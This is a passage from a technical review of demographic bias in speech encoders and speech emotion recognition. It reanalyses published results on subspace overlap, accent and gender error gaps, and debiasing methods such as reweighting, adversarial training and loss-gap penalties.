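Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so Shamsaie and Modarressi compare whole subspaces. They find the eight directions that best separate recordings of different sentences, and the eight that best separate different voices. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in the sentence subspace and any direction in the voice subspace. The next is the smallest angle that remains among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on up to θ₈. Their measure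 is the average squared cosine:

Λ = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₈) / 8

Λ is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Shamsaie and Modarressi call it "aggregate leakage", but a representation can reveal gender perfectly even when Λ is 0, so "overlap" is a less confusing name.

Their main proposition says that the average disparity grows with Λ. Suppose a classifier reads a random direction in the sentence subspace. On average, a fraction Λ of that direction's squared length lies in the voice subspace. If the two groups differ by δ in a random voice direction, their difference picks up one eighth of that fraction, so

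average of D² = δ²Λ/8

If only a share ρ² of a classifier's squared length lies in the sentence subspace, the average is at least ρ² times as large.

In the worst case, the groups differ along the voice direction that overlaps most with the sentences, though they need not. If the classifier then uses a direction at an angle α to the matching sentence direction, that direction is at most α + θ₁ away from the voice direction, and the groups' average scores must differ by at least δ cos(α + θ₁). A gap is therefore unavoidable when α + θ₁ is less than 90°.

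### Ten encoders on a synthetic grid

Shamsaie and Modarressi built TRIAD, a grid of 28,800 synthetic recordings, to measure overlap. Google's speech synthesiser Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS read 120 emotionally neutral sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, such as angry, sad, bored and whispered. The voices combine two genders, three age bands and four accents (General American, Indian, Spanish-accented and Mandarin-accented English). Every voice reads every sentence in every style, so the wording and emotion of a recording carry no information about its voice. The demographic attributes are perceived, since a synthetic voice has no speaker to report them.

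The table gives the overlap for ten encoders, along with two differences between groups. "Fidelity" is the share of variation that comes from the sentence or style itself, measured along the directions that best separate the sentences or styles. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest group fidelity.

| Encoder | Overlap of voice and sentence (Λ) | Accent spread in sentence fidelity | Gender spread in style fidelity |
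|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.51 | 0.089 | 0.031 |
| Parakeet | 0.56 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 0.49 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.46 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| HuBERT | 0.30 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| WavLM | 0.29 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| emotion2vec | 0.31 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Mimi | 0.44 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| WavTokenizer | 0.47 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Shamsaie and Modarressi measured disparity across 4,000 classifier directions and found that it had a correlation of 0.93 with overlap. This correlation is at least partly built into their definitions, although they call it an empirical finding and not a tautology. They define the classifier directions as coming from the sentence subspace and the group differences as coming from the voice subspace, and the angles between these two subspaces determine Λ. The disparity then follows from Λ by algebra, and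 drawing more directions only brings the measured disparity closer to the value the formula gives.

The accent spread is better evidence, because its calculation doesn't use the angles. Its correlation with overlap across the ten encoders is 0.94. However, the encoders belong to families, and the four at the top of the table, which specialise in what people say, have both more overlap and larger accent spreads than the four self-supervised ones below them. Training mainly on American speech could produce both without one causing the other.

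The gender spread in style fidelity is the column most relevant to emotion. Its correlation with overlap is −0.43, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten encoders. The only encoder trained specifically on emotion, emotion2vec, has the largest gender spread but one of the lowest overlaps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Λ measures the overlap between voice and sentences, while an emotion recogniser uses directions that separate emotions. The same mathematics would apply to the overlap between voice and style, but the published figures for the ten encoders don't include it.

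The theorem also covers only linear classifiers and their average scores. Two groups can have the same average scores but different error rates. Suppose angry recordings score +1 on average and other recordings score −1 in each of two accent groups, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first accent and 1 for the second because the encoder represents the second less precisely. With a cut-off at 0, the error rate is 2% for the first accent and 16% for the second.

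A single synthesiser made all the voices, so a "Mandarin accent" in the grid is one system's version of it. Shamsaie and Modarressi checked their results on 60 hours of real conversation. Between the conversations and the grid, the correlation was 0.93 for the ranking of the encoders and 0.86 for the differences between groups. The synthesiser is therefore unlikely to explain all the disparities, though it may exaggerate some of them.

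### Two commercial models

Shamsaie and Modarressi also played the grid to two commercial models that take speech directly, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. Each model answered a comprehension question about every sentence, in 24 voices and four styles. OpenAI's model answered 93.8% correctly for General American voices, 91.2% for Indian, 89.6% for Spanish-accented and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. Google's model answered 94.6% correctly for General American voices and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented ones. Both models made about 1.9 times as many errors for the Mandarin-accented voices as for the General American ones.

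Both models recognised the style of women's voices better than that of men's (71.4% compared with 65.2% for OpenAI's model, and 73.0% compared with 67.9% for Google's). Changing only the voice also changed the models' responses. After subtracting random variation, this change in OpenAI's model was 23% as large as the change from using a different sentence, and in Google's it was 19% as large.

The accent gap in OpenAI's model suggests that the disparity isn't limited to Google models processing speech from a Google synthesiser. But both models were tested on the same recordings, so if the synthesiser makes men's anger less distinct than women's, both would recognise men's anger less often. Neither company gives access to its model's representations, so this audit can't test whether overlap caused the gaps.

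### Separating attributes instead of deleting them

Shamsaie and Modarressi designed ORCA, a small adapter network with 1.9 million parameters, to reduce overlap without removing speaker information. It adjusts the output of a frozen encoder. Its three output layers, one each for sentence, voice and style, are trained to place recordings with the same label close together. Training also penalizes overlap between the directions these layers use, and each batch contains equal numbers of clips from all 24 voices.

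With WavLM, ORCA reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.08, the accent spread from 0.041 to 0.019 and the gender spread in style from 0.036 to 0.013. Fidelity for voice rose from 0.84 to 0.86. The representation still identifies the voice at least as well as before, so ORCA can't replace adversarial removal if the aim is privacy.

The gaps also narrowed on real speech. On CREMA-D, the difference between men and women in unweighted average recall (UAR) fell from 4.4 to 1.8 percentage points. On MSP-Podcast, the gender gap in the concordance correlation coefficient for valence fell from 0.07 to 0.03. Shamsaie and Modarressi report that no group did worse as a result.

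Reduced overlap may not be the only reason for these good results in emotion recognition. Without the overlap penalty, Λ was 0.21 and the accent spread was 0.034, so the penalty matters. Without balanced batches, Λ was 0.10, almost as low as with the full method, but the accent spread was 0.029, compared with 0.019 for the full method. ORCA's training data also included balanced samples of labelled real speech, apparently from the same emotion collections. Some of the improvement on CREMA-D could come from that extra training, but the published tests of ORCA's separate parts covered only accent gaps.

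### Tests on transcription and text models

The relationship looks less clear in other models. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict gender from Whisper's encoder in 19 languages. The probes' success had a correlation of −0.65 with how much higher the transcription error was for women than for men. Where gender was easier to predict, Whisper transcribed women relatively better, and in some languages better than men. The correlation therefore concerns which gender has the advantage, not the size of the gap. It also does not support their suggestion that making gender harder to predict could reduce disparities, because Whisper made relatively more errors for women where gender was harder to predict.

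Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested the link more directly. They compared ordinary training with seven ways of reducing bias, on two tasks. The first task was to judge from DeepMoji's representations whether a tweet was happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African-American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. The second task was to predict people's occupations from biographies. The table gives the accuracy of a new attacker, in per cent, and the root mean square gap in true positive rate between groups, in percentage points.

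| Method | Sentiment: dialect leakage | Sentiment: error gap | Occupation: gender leakage | Occupation: error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 86.7 | 14.4 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Model receives the group label | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Resampling to equalise errors | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
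| Reweighting to equalise errors | 85.7 | 9.9 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
| Mixing the groups overall | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
| Mixing the groups within each label | 80.1 | 15.9 | 84.9 | 14.8 |

The model that received the group label leaked it completely, yet it had one of the smallest error gaps on both tasks. Its training data was balanced, so it could use the label to adjust for dialect without associating one dialect with happiness. Mixing the groups overall made dialect almost undetectable but left a slightly larger gap. In occupation prediction, it reduced leakage by 22 points but did not narrow the gap.

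Shen and colleagues report correlations of 0.072 and −0.222 between how well a method hides the attribute and how equal its errors are, and conclude that there is little or no linear relationship. These correlations are weaker evidence than the individual cases because they cover so few methods that a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. The researchers fitted a distribution to five runs of each method and drew 20,000 simulated results from each family of methods, but this did not increase the number of methods compared.

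In emotion recognition, too, hiding gender had no consistent effect on the gap in results between men and women. Jaiswal and Mower Provost therefore advise checking each dataset for harm to one group, even when privacy improves.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, an earlier study of text, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether stereotyped associations, instead of leakage, predict unequal errors. They made word embeddings more or less biased and trained hundreds of models on them. They then compared an association score of the same kind as SpEAT with error gaps in detecting hate speech and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. No correlation held across all tasks and languages, and some correlations were negative.

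Mismatched measures explain some of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using association scores based on words from each task's own test. Correlations were moderate to high on the pronoun task, but there was still little or no correlation on the hate speech task.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022), leakage predicted unequal results better than association scores did. The researchers fine-tuned the text encoder RoBERTa on several altered versions of the training data and measured leakage by how easily a probe could learn to predict gender. In the pronoun task, leakage explained 82% of the variation in one error gap and 84% in another. In occupation prediction, it explained at most 35% for any measure.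 Even a strong correlation may not carry over to new data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated some of these tests but measured internal bias on a different dataset from the errors, and the share explained fell to 2.5%.

### Leakage among examples with the same label

An error gap is itself a form of leakage. Suppose a recogniser catches 80% of angry men and 60% of angry women. Among angry recordings, someone who sees only the recogniser's output can guess "man" when it reports anger and "woman" when it doesn't. This is right for 80% of the men and 40% of the women, for a UAR of 0.6. In general, a gap g in true positive rate allows a UAR of

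½ + g/2

The same is true of false positive rates among recordings without anger. If the representation contains no information about the group among recordings with the same label, error rates for that label must therefore be equal across groups.

Hiding the group overall gives no such guarantee if raters hear anger more often in group A than in group B, as in the earlier example. An encoder can make the two groups' representations look alike overall only by making some of B's calm recordings resemble angry ones, or some of A's angry recordings resemble calm ones. Either change makes the groups easier to tell apart among recordings with the same label.

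Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets of personal data and two diagnoses from chest X-rays. They removed half of the positive examples from one group to make the groups' base rates differ, then trained models to hide the group overall. They measured leakage by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The table compares ordinary models with those trained to hide the group. The error gap combines the differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

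| Data | Leakage overall | Leakage within a label | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.98 → 0.63 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
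| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.98 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.65 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

Overall leakage fell in every row, but the error gap rose in four and fell in three. The gap moved in the same direction as leakage within a label in every row except the first. Seven rows are too few to establish a rule, and the two X-ray tasks come from the same collection, but this is the pattern one would expect.

In the Dutch data, hiding the group overall left almost no leakage, at least as an ordinary probe measures it, but results were still unequal. The probe barely beat chance, while the error gap was 0.31. When Parikh and colleagues instead hid the group only within each label, leakage was higher, with an overall probe AUC of 0.68, but the error gap was just 0.03. The model was also much better at its task, with an AUC of 0.89 instead of 0.71.

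None of these datasets contains speech, and a recogniser trained this way on emotion would still inherit any bias in the raters' labels.

### When a classifier ignores the information

Speech models also show leakage without much disparity. *Fairness and Privacy in Voice Biometrics* (2023) examined a wav2vec 2.0 model that identifies speakers. A gender classifier reached an AUC of 97% on the model's embeddings, yet speaker recognition was about equally accurate for men and women.

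Erasing an attribute from a model can help show whether the model uses it. In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) used LEACE to erase gender from every layer of two transcription models. Wav2vec 2.0's word error rate on audiobooks hardly changed, from 2.76% to 2.77%, although probes had found gender throughout the original model. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of erasure as minimal, but HuBERT's error rate rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, a relative increase of 40%. HuBERT either used gender or stored it together with other information it used. These overall error rates don't show whether the gap between men and women changed.

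A classifier that makes little use of gender may use it more after retraining. In their occupation task, Orgad and colleagues balanced the training data by discarding examples until men and women were equally common in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap in true positive rate fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained nearly as easy to extract from the encoder. The researchers then froze the encoder and retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced data, and the correlation rose to 0.70. Developers of emotion recognisers often do something similar, attaching new final layers to an existing encoder, so an encoder that passed a fairness test in one product may need retesting in the next.

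## Unequal errors in speech emotion recognition, and training methods that narrow them

Developers can measure error gaps between demographic groups, and reduce them through training, without knowing how much demographic information a representation leaks. In speech, the gap between men and women ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the balance of the training data. Giving more weight to rare combinations of gender and emotion during training narrows this gap most reliably, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. There is much less evidence on age and race.

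### The first gender debiasing study

In 2019, Gorrostieta and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first study of gender debiasing in speech emotion recognition. They trained a network to rate activation on 15,132 podcast clips, only 18% of them from women, and tested it on 9,036 clips, 67% of them from women. They tried two remedies. One added a loss term that penalised differences in recall between men and women at both low and high activation. The other used an adversary trained to predict gender from the model's output and the true activation class. Because the adversary already had the class, training did not push the model to remove gender information that the class itself reveals, so this method aims at equalised odds rather than demographic parity.

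| Training | Overall CCC | CCC, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.684 | −0.234 |
| Recall penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 |
| Adversary | 0.518 | +0.072 |

The penalty removed about a quarter of the gap with little loss in performance. The adversary reversed the gap, but it also reduced overall agreement with the raters by a quarter, and its results on the validation data varied widely with the random seed.

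Gorrostieta and colleagues mainly blame the shortage of women in the training data, and suspect that their acoustic features suited lower voices better. They also reduced the audio to 8,000 samples per second because they were interested in call centres. Recognition could be worse for women on real calls, since telephone codecs degrade their speech more than men's, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*. But in *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues found slightly better overall results for women, with some emotions recognised better in women and others in men.

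### Speech language models in three languages

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five speech language models, which are large language models that take audio directly. The clips were lines from the television series *Friends* in English, Japanese and German, so the three languages shared much of their dialogue. Each model chose among seven emotions, first from the audio alone and then from the audio with a correct transcript. The researchers assigned each speaker's gender from the video, the audio and cast lists.

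The table gives weighted F1 (the average F1 over emotions, with common emotions counting more) and the average gap between men and women. The gap is the mean of the differences in true positive rate, false positive rate, weighted F1 and accuracy, in percentage points. All figures are averages over the three languages.

| Model | F1, audio only | Gap, audio only | F1, with transcript | Gap, with transcript |
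|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 5.5 | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 44.8 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 45.9 | 4.4 | 52.7 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 4.0 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 32.5 | 4.9 |

The transcript raised F1 for four of the five models. Among those four, the gap narrowed for Voxtral and Kimi-Audio and widened for GPT-4o mini and Ultravox.

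Results also depended on the language. With audio alone, GPT-4o mini had an average gap of 6.0 points in English, 3.7 in German and 2.6 in Japanese. Adding the transcript reduced the English gap to 4.2 but raised the German gap to 6.0 and the Japanese gap to 4.3, so testing only in English would have missed the increases.

The exact sizes of these gaps call for some caution. The Japanese and German clips kept the emotion labels of the English originals, although an actor may deliver a line differently in another language. *Friends* has only three women and three men in its lead roles, so a gap between men and women may partly reflect differences between a few characters. All five models are also small or fairly old.

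### How a poor model can look fair

With audio alone, Ultravox had both the smallest gap and the lowest F1, and the two probably go together. Suppose a model that listens to a clip recognises anger in 80% of angry women and 60% of angry men. But it uses the recording only in a share q of cases, and otherwise picks one of the seven emotions at random. With t for the rate it achieves when it listens, its true positive rate for either gender is

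q × t + (1 − q)/7

The guessing term is the same for women and men, so it cancels out and the gap is q × 20 points. The gap is 20 points if the model always uses the audio, 5 if it does so a quarter of the time, and zero if it never does. Ultravox fits this pattern, because its gap more than doubled when the transcript improved its accuracy.

A model that answered at random also had a small gender gap and a low F1 in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (Lin, Chou and Lee, 2025). Its gap in true positive rate between men and women was 0.06, compared with 0.28 for an ordinary recogniser, and its F1 was 0.36, compared with 0.65. None of the dozen or so debiasing methods in the study produced a gap as small as the random model's.

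A small gap therefore means little unless the model is also reasonably accurate. In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) propose separate tests for each property in the title. They use simulations to set the fairness thresholds according to the test data. In their view, failing a fairness test suggests that the model is probably unfair to a group, but passing does not prove that it is fair.

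### Penalising the largest gap

Pang and colleagues also designed a training method and applied it to Qwen2-Audio. Let L(ℓ, F) and L(ℓ, M) be the average losses on women's and men's clips in language ℓ. The gap in each language, and the largest gap, are

Δ(ℓ) = |L(ℓ, F) − L(ℓ, M)| and Δₘₐₓ = the largest Δ(ℓ)

Training minimises

L_emo + λΔₘₐₓ²

where L_emo is the ordinary loss on all clips. Using the largest gap prevents a big disparity in one language from hiding behind small ones in the others. The loss also changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, whereas recall jumps whenever a clip crosses the threshold, so gradient descent can act on a difference in loss more easily.

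The weight λ starts at zero, so the model first learns to recognise emotion. At each check on held-out development data, the training procedure updates it:

λ ← λ + 0.5 × (Δ_dev − 0.02)

Here Δ_dev is the gap on the development data, and the procedure keeps λ between 0 and 10. A gap of 0.10 raises λ by 0.04, while a gap below 0.02 lowers it. The table compares this adaptive weight with fixed ones.

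| Weight λ | F1, audio only | Gap, audio only | F1, with transcript | Gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 47.5 | 5.0 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 47.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 2.8 | 35.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 29.7 | 2.5 | 30.9 | 2.5 |
| Adaptive | 51.4 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 3.5 |

With audio alone, a fixed weight of 10 gives an average gap of 2.5 points and an F1 of 29.7, compared with 4.3 and 51.4 for the adaptive weight. The fixed weight's F1 is even lower than the 34.9 that Qwen2-Audio scored before any fine-tuning. Some of the apparent gain in fairness is probably due to the Ultravox effect again.

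A heavy penalty on the gap between groups can favor a model that only guesses. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0 for women and 1.3 for men, and the two groups are equally common. The average loss is 1.15 and the squared gap is 0.09, so with a penalty weight of λ = 10 the total is 2.05. A model that gives each of the seven emotions a probability of 1/7 has a loss of ln 7 = 1.95 for everyone and no gap, so its total is lower. With λ = 1, the first model has the lower total, at 1.24.

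Chance makes this worse because Pang and colleagues updated the model on only 64 clips at a time, or about 11 for each gender in each language. If the loss varies between clips with a standard deviation of 1, the squared difference between two averages of 11 clips will average about 2/11 = 0.18, even for a model that is equally good for both genders. With λ = 10, that adds 1.8 to the total. The model can avoid this penalty by guessing, which makes its loss the same for every clip.

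The adaptive weight is clearly better than the fixed ones, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain. With audio alone, the gap in true positive rate fell from 11.3 to 6.4 points, but the other three gaps widened slightly. With the transcript, ordinary fine-tuning had the smaller average gap. Although the penalty targets the worst language, the accuracy gap in German with audio alone was 9.2 points, compared with 3.3 for Qwen2-Audio before fine-tuning. Groups with equal average loss can still differ in accuracy, because loss also depends on the model's confidence.

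The study used a single random seed, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. Its audio-only results for the squared and unsquared penalties match to two decimal places on all seven measures. Two separate training runs are unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may have been copied by mistake.

### Balancing and reweighting

Other methods change how much each clip counts. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues also tested 13 remedies on the training data they had skewed to a ratio of 1:20. In one of the CREMA-D training sets, 58 sad clips came from women and two from men.

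Downsampling discards clips until men and women are equally common in each emotion. It would keep two sad clips from each gender, and only 166 of the 1,776 clips in that training set. Reweighting keeps all the clips but multiplies the loss on each by

n(c) / n(c, g)

where n(c) is the number of clips with emotion c, and n(c, g) is the number of those from gender g. Each sad clip from a man then counts 60/2 = 30 times, and each one from a woman 60/58 = 1.03 times, so both genders have the same total weight.

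Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever gender currently has the higher loss. A small group is easy to memorise, which can make its training loss misleadingly low. An adjusted version therefore adds λ/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With λ = 4, this adds 0.21 to the loss for women, who have 357 clips in the same training set, and 0.11 to the loss for men, who have 1,419.

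The table gives F1 and the root mean square gap in true positive rate for recognisers built on WavLM. The last row shows ordinary training on data with equal numbers of men and women in each emotion.

| Method | Podcasts: F1 | Podcasts: gap | CREMA-D: F1 | CREMA-D: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
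| Worst group | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Worst group, adjusted for size | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Penalty on error gaps | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Gender adversary | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary training, balanced data | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Reweighting cut the gap on CREMA-D by 40% without lowering F1. Lin and colleagues describe its F1 as comparable to that of ordinary training, but on podcasts it fell from 0.43 to 0.37. Balanced data gave the same gap on podcasts with a smaller loss of F1, and the best F1 of all on CREMA-D. A developer who can collect more clips of the rare combinations should probably do so before trying to repair a skewed collection. (ORCA, the adapter that separates voice from emotion, also relied partly on balanced batches.)

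Worst-group training had no effect on the podcast gap, perhaps because the method compares the total loss for men with the total loss for women. A model that misses women's anger and men's sadness equally often can have the same total loss for both groups.

The adversary had the worst gaps, although it reduced the demographic parity gap on podcasts from 0.12 to 0.03. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing gender disrupts the relationships between emotions that occur together. A simpler explanation is that their adversary did not receive the emotion label, unlike the one in Gorrostieta and colleagues' study. With label frequencies this uneven, hiding gender overall can widen the error gap, as it did in several of Parikh and colleagues' tests.

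Neither explanation accounts for the size of the effect. On CREMA-D, the adversarial model had an F1 gap of 0.66 between men and women and an overall F1 of 0.64. If the overall score weights men and women equally, a typical emotion would have an F1 of about 0.97 for one gender and 0.31 for the other. Hiding gender seems unlikely to make a recogniser almost perfect for either, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

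### Training without demographic labels

Reweighting requires the gender of every speaker, which many datasets do not record. In their 2025 study of subgroup disparities, Lin and colleagues tried two substitutes for recorded gender. One was a classifier that predicted gender from the voice and was right for 94.4% of CREMA-D clips. For the other, they used k-means to group the clips into 16 clusters of similar voices, based on embeddings from a speaker-recognition model.

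The researchers then applied the same balancing methods to these inferred groups. The table shows the results on the skewed CREMA-D data, where ordinary training produced an F1 of 0.651 and a gender gap of 0.278.

| Groups used in training | Reweighting: F1 | Reweighting: gap | Downsampling: F1 | Downsampling: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gender | 0.646 | 0.171 | 0.598 | 0.094 |
| Predicted gender | 0.647 | 0.197 | 0.580 | 0.137 |
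| 16 voice clusters | 0.642 | 0.237 | 0.561 | 0.201 |

Reweighting by predicted gender achieved about three quarters of the reduction that recorded gender did, and reweighting by cluster achieved nearly two fifths. Averaged over four balancing methods, using clusters lowered F1 by 4.8% and using recorded gender lowered it by 4.3%, but downsampling accounts for much of that loss. Reweighting by cluster lowered F1 by only 1.4%. If a company has no gender labels because of privacy rules, those rules may also forbid predicting gender, which would make clusters the safer choice.

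Tsai and colleagues do not use groups. They first train a recogniser briefly, so that it has probably learned only the easiest patterns. They then split the clips for each emotion into an easy half, on which this recogniser has a low loss, and a hard half. They use voice conversion software to copy the easy clips in the voices of speakers from the hard half, and train the final recogniser on the originals and the copies. If most of the easy clips for happiness come from women, some of the copies will have the same delivery in a man's voice.

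On the same skewed CREMA-D data, this reduced the gender gap from 0.278 to 0.233, while F1 stayed at 0.65. Copies from randomly paired clips did almost as well, with a gap of 0.240. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from training the model on the same expression in more voices, as in the Hume AI imitation studies. Choosing easy and hard clips adds little, since the gap varied from 0.231 to 0.245 depending on when the first recogniser stopped training. The method also assumes that the software preserves emotion equally well in every voice.

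### Equal errors in a second language

A method that narrows the gap between men and women in one language may narrow it less in another. Upadhyay and colleagues trained recognisers on English podcasts, adapted them to Taiwanese Mandarin and tested them on both. Their best adaptation method linked the languages through similar speech sounds. For anger, its unweighted average recall (UAR) was 65% for men and 68% for women in English, but 58% and 72% in Mandarin.

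They then reweighted the English training data. The table gives the average gaps over four emotions, where 0 means equal treatment.

| Language | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.21 |
| Mandarin | 0.55 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.44 |

In Upadhyay and colleagues' results, the parity gap fell by about as much in Mandarin as in English. It started higher in Mandarin, so the treated model was about as unequal there as the untreated model had been in English. The equalised odds gap improved less. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that fairness in the first language does not carry over.

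Their own remedy uses gender labels from both languages. Adversarial training hides gender, while a second loss term pulls together clips from speakers of the same gender, in either language, and pushes apart clips from speakers of different genders. The two terms seem to work against each other, since pushing men and women apart makes gender easier to detect. Even so, adding the second term reduced the average Mandarin gaps from 0.28 to 0.23 for parity and from 0.34 to 0.24 for equalised odds. Overall UAR in Mandarin was 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than with no fairness method.

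These results may be unstable. The reweighted model's UAR for anger is eight points higher for women than for men in one set of results and eight points lower in the other, although both sets use the same Mandarin test data.

### Similar clips with different answers

All these methods compare group averages, and equalising those averages can require treating similar people differently. Suppose a recogniser reports anger above a score of 0.5 and detects a smaller share of angry women than angry men. A developer could equalise the rates by lowering the threshold to 0.4 for women only. If a man and a woman then record very similar clips that both score 0.45, the system labels only the woman angry. This achieves group fairness but violates individual fairness, the principle that similar cases should get similar answers.

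*Only Subsets Matters* (2026) describes a recogniser that is first trained to reduce gender bias and then calibrated to make its answers more consistent across similar clips. Most clips benefited, but a small subset remained hard to treat fairly. These clips had extreme or unusual emotion ratings and varied more acoustically, and a disproportionate number came from particular speakers.

That agrees with van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's finding that the way people express emotion varies more between individuals than between men and women. A recogniser could have no gender gap and still regularly misclassify certain people's emotions. Unusual ratings may also reflect the rater, as Chien and Lee's rater-specific models suggest.

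### Age and race

The evidence on age and race comes from CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak 12 sentences. MSP-Podcast and MSP-Improv, which Tsai and colleagues also used, record only gender. Lin and colleagues' ordinary recogniser had a gap in true positive rate of 0.183 between Caucasian, African American and Asian actors, and 0.153 between actors aged 20–35, 36–49 and 50–75. The gender gap was 0.278, but only because they had skewed the training data by gender. With balanced data, the gender gap in *EMO-Debias* was 0.10, smaller than the gaps for race and age. However, each test set has only about 18 actors, so chance can easily enlarge gaps between three age or racial groups.

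Clusters of similar voices need not correspond to gender, so using them might also narrow gaps for other attributes. Reweighting by cluster narrowed the gap to 0.147 for race and 0.140 for age. On average, four balancing methods reduced the gap by 17% for race and 13% for age and lowered F1 by 4.8%, but demographic parity hardly changed. With 32 clusters instead of 16, the gap fell by only 8% for race and 10% for age. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error, and with so few actors, changes this small could be due to chance. Tsai and colleagues also report a better balance of accuracy and fairness for race and age than six rival methods achieved.

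Ogunnubi and colleagues also used their model of recognisers' errors to estimate the effects of race and age. This method, the weighted attribute measure, defines the error for each clip and emotion as

e = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the clip has that emotion label and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the recogniser gave it. The model receives the speaker's sex, race, ethnicity and age group, along with 100 numbers from the recogniser's representation. It codes each attribute as +1 for men, Caucasian actors, non-Hispanic actors and those aged 20–35, and −1 for everyone else. The weight it learns for an attribute is the score. A positive score means more error for the group coded +1. The table gives the scores for HuBERT and then WavLM.

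| Emotion | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004, −0.025 | −0.075, −0.060 | 0.041, 0.030 |
| Disgust | −0.027, −0.023 | −0.004, 0.005 | 0.047, 0.051 |
| Fear | 0.055, 0.071 | −0.037, −0.037 | −0.037, −0.046 |
| Happiness | 0.140, 0.180 | −0.023, −0.041 | 0.015, 0.001 |
| Neutral | −0.057, −0.058 | 0.080, 0.080 | 0.071, 0.059 |
| Sadness | −0.068, −0.073 | 0.039, 0.045 | 0.040, 0.053 |

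Ogunnubi and colleagues conclude that race contributes only weakly overall. But for anger, race has the largest score with both encoders, and the error is higher for actors who are not Caucasian. Averaging over emotions would hide this, because the scores for neutral and sad speech are in the opposite direction.

To check the measure, the researchers created artificial errors that depended on chosen attributes. The measure's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a standard statistic for that dependence, but the simple false positive rate did almost as well, with an absolute correlation of 0.79. The researchers added the extra errors only to the group coded +1, so the test could not show whether the measure detects bias in the other direction.

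The measure is meant to capture how attributes act together, but adding up one score per attribute cannot do this fully. In one of the artificial examples, the error for anger is 0.9 for young men and 0.1 for everyone else. The best sum of separate effects is

0.3 + 0.2 × age + 0.2 × sex

This predicts an error of 0.7 for young men, 0.3 for young women and older men, and −0.1 for older women. The predicted error is too low for the one group the recogniser fails, and it differs between groups on which the recogniser performs equally.

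## Gender and age in text emotion recognition

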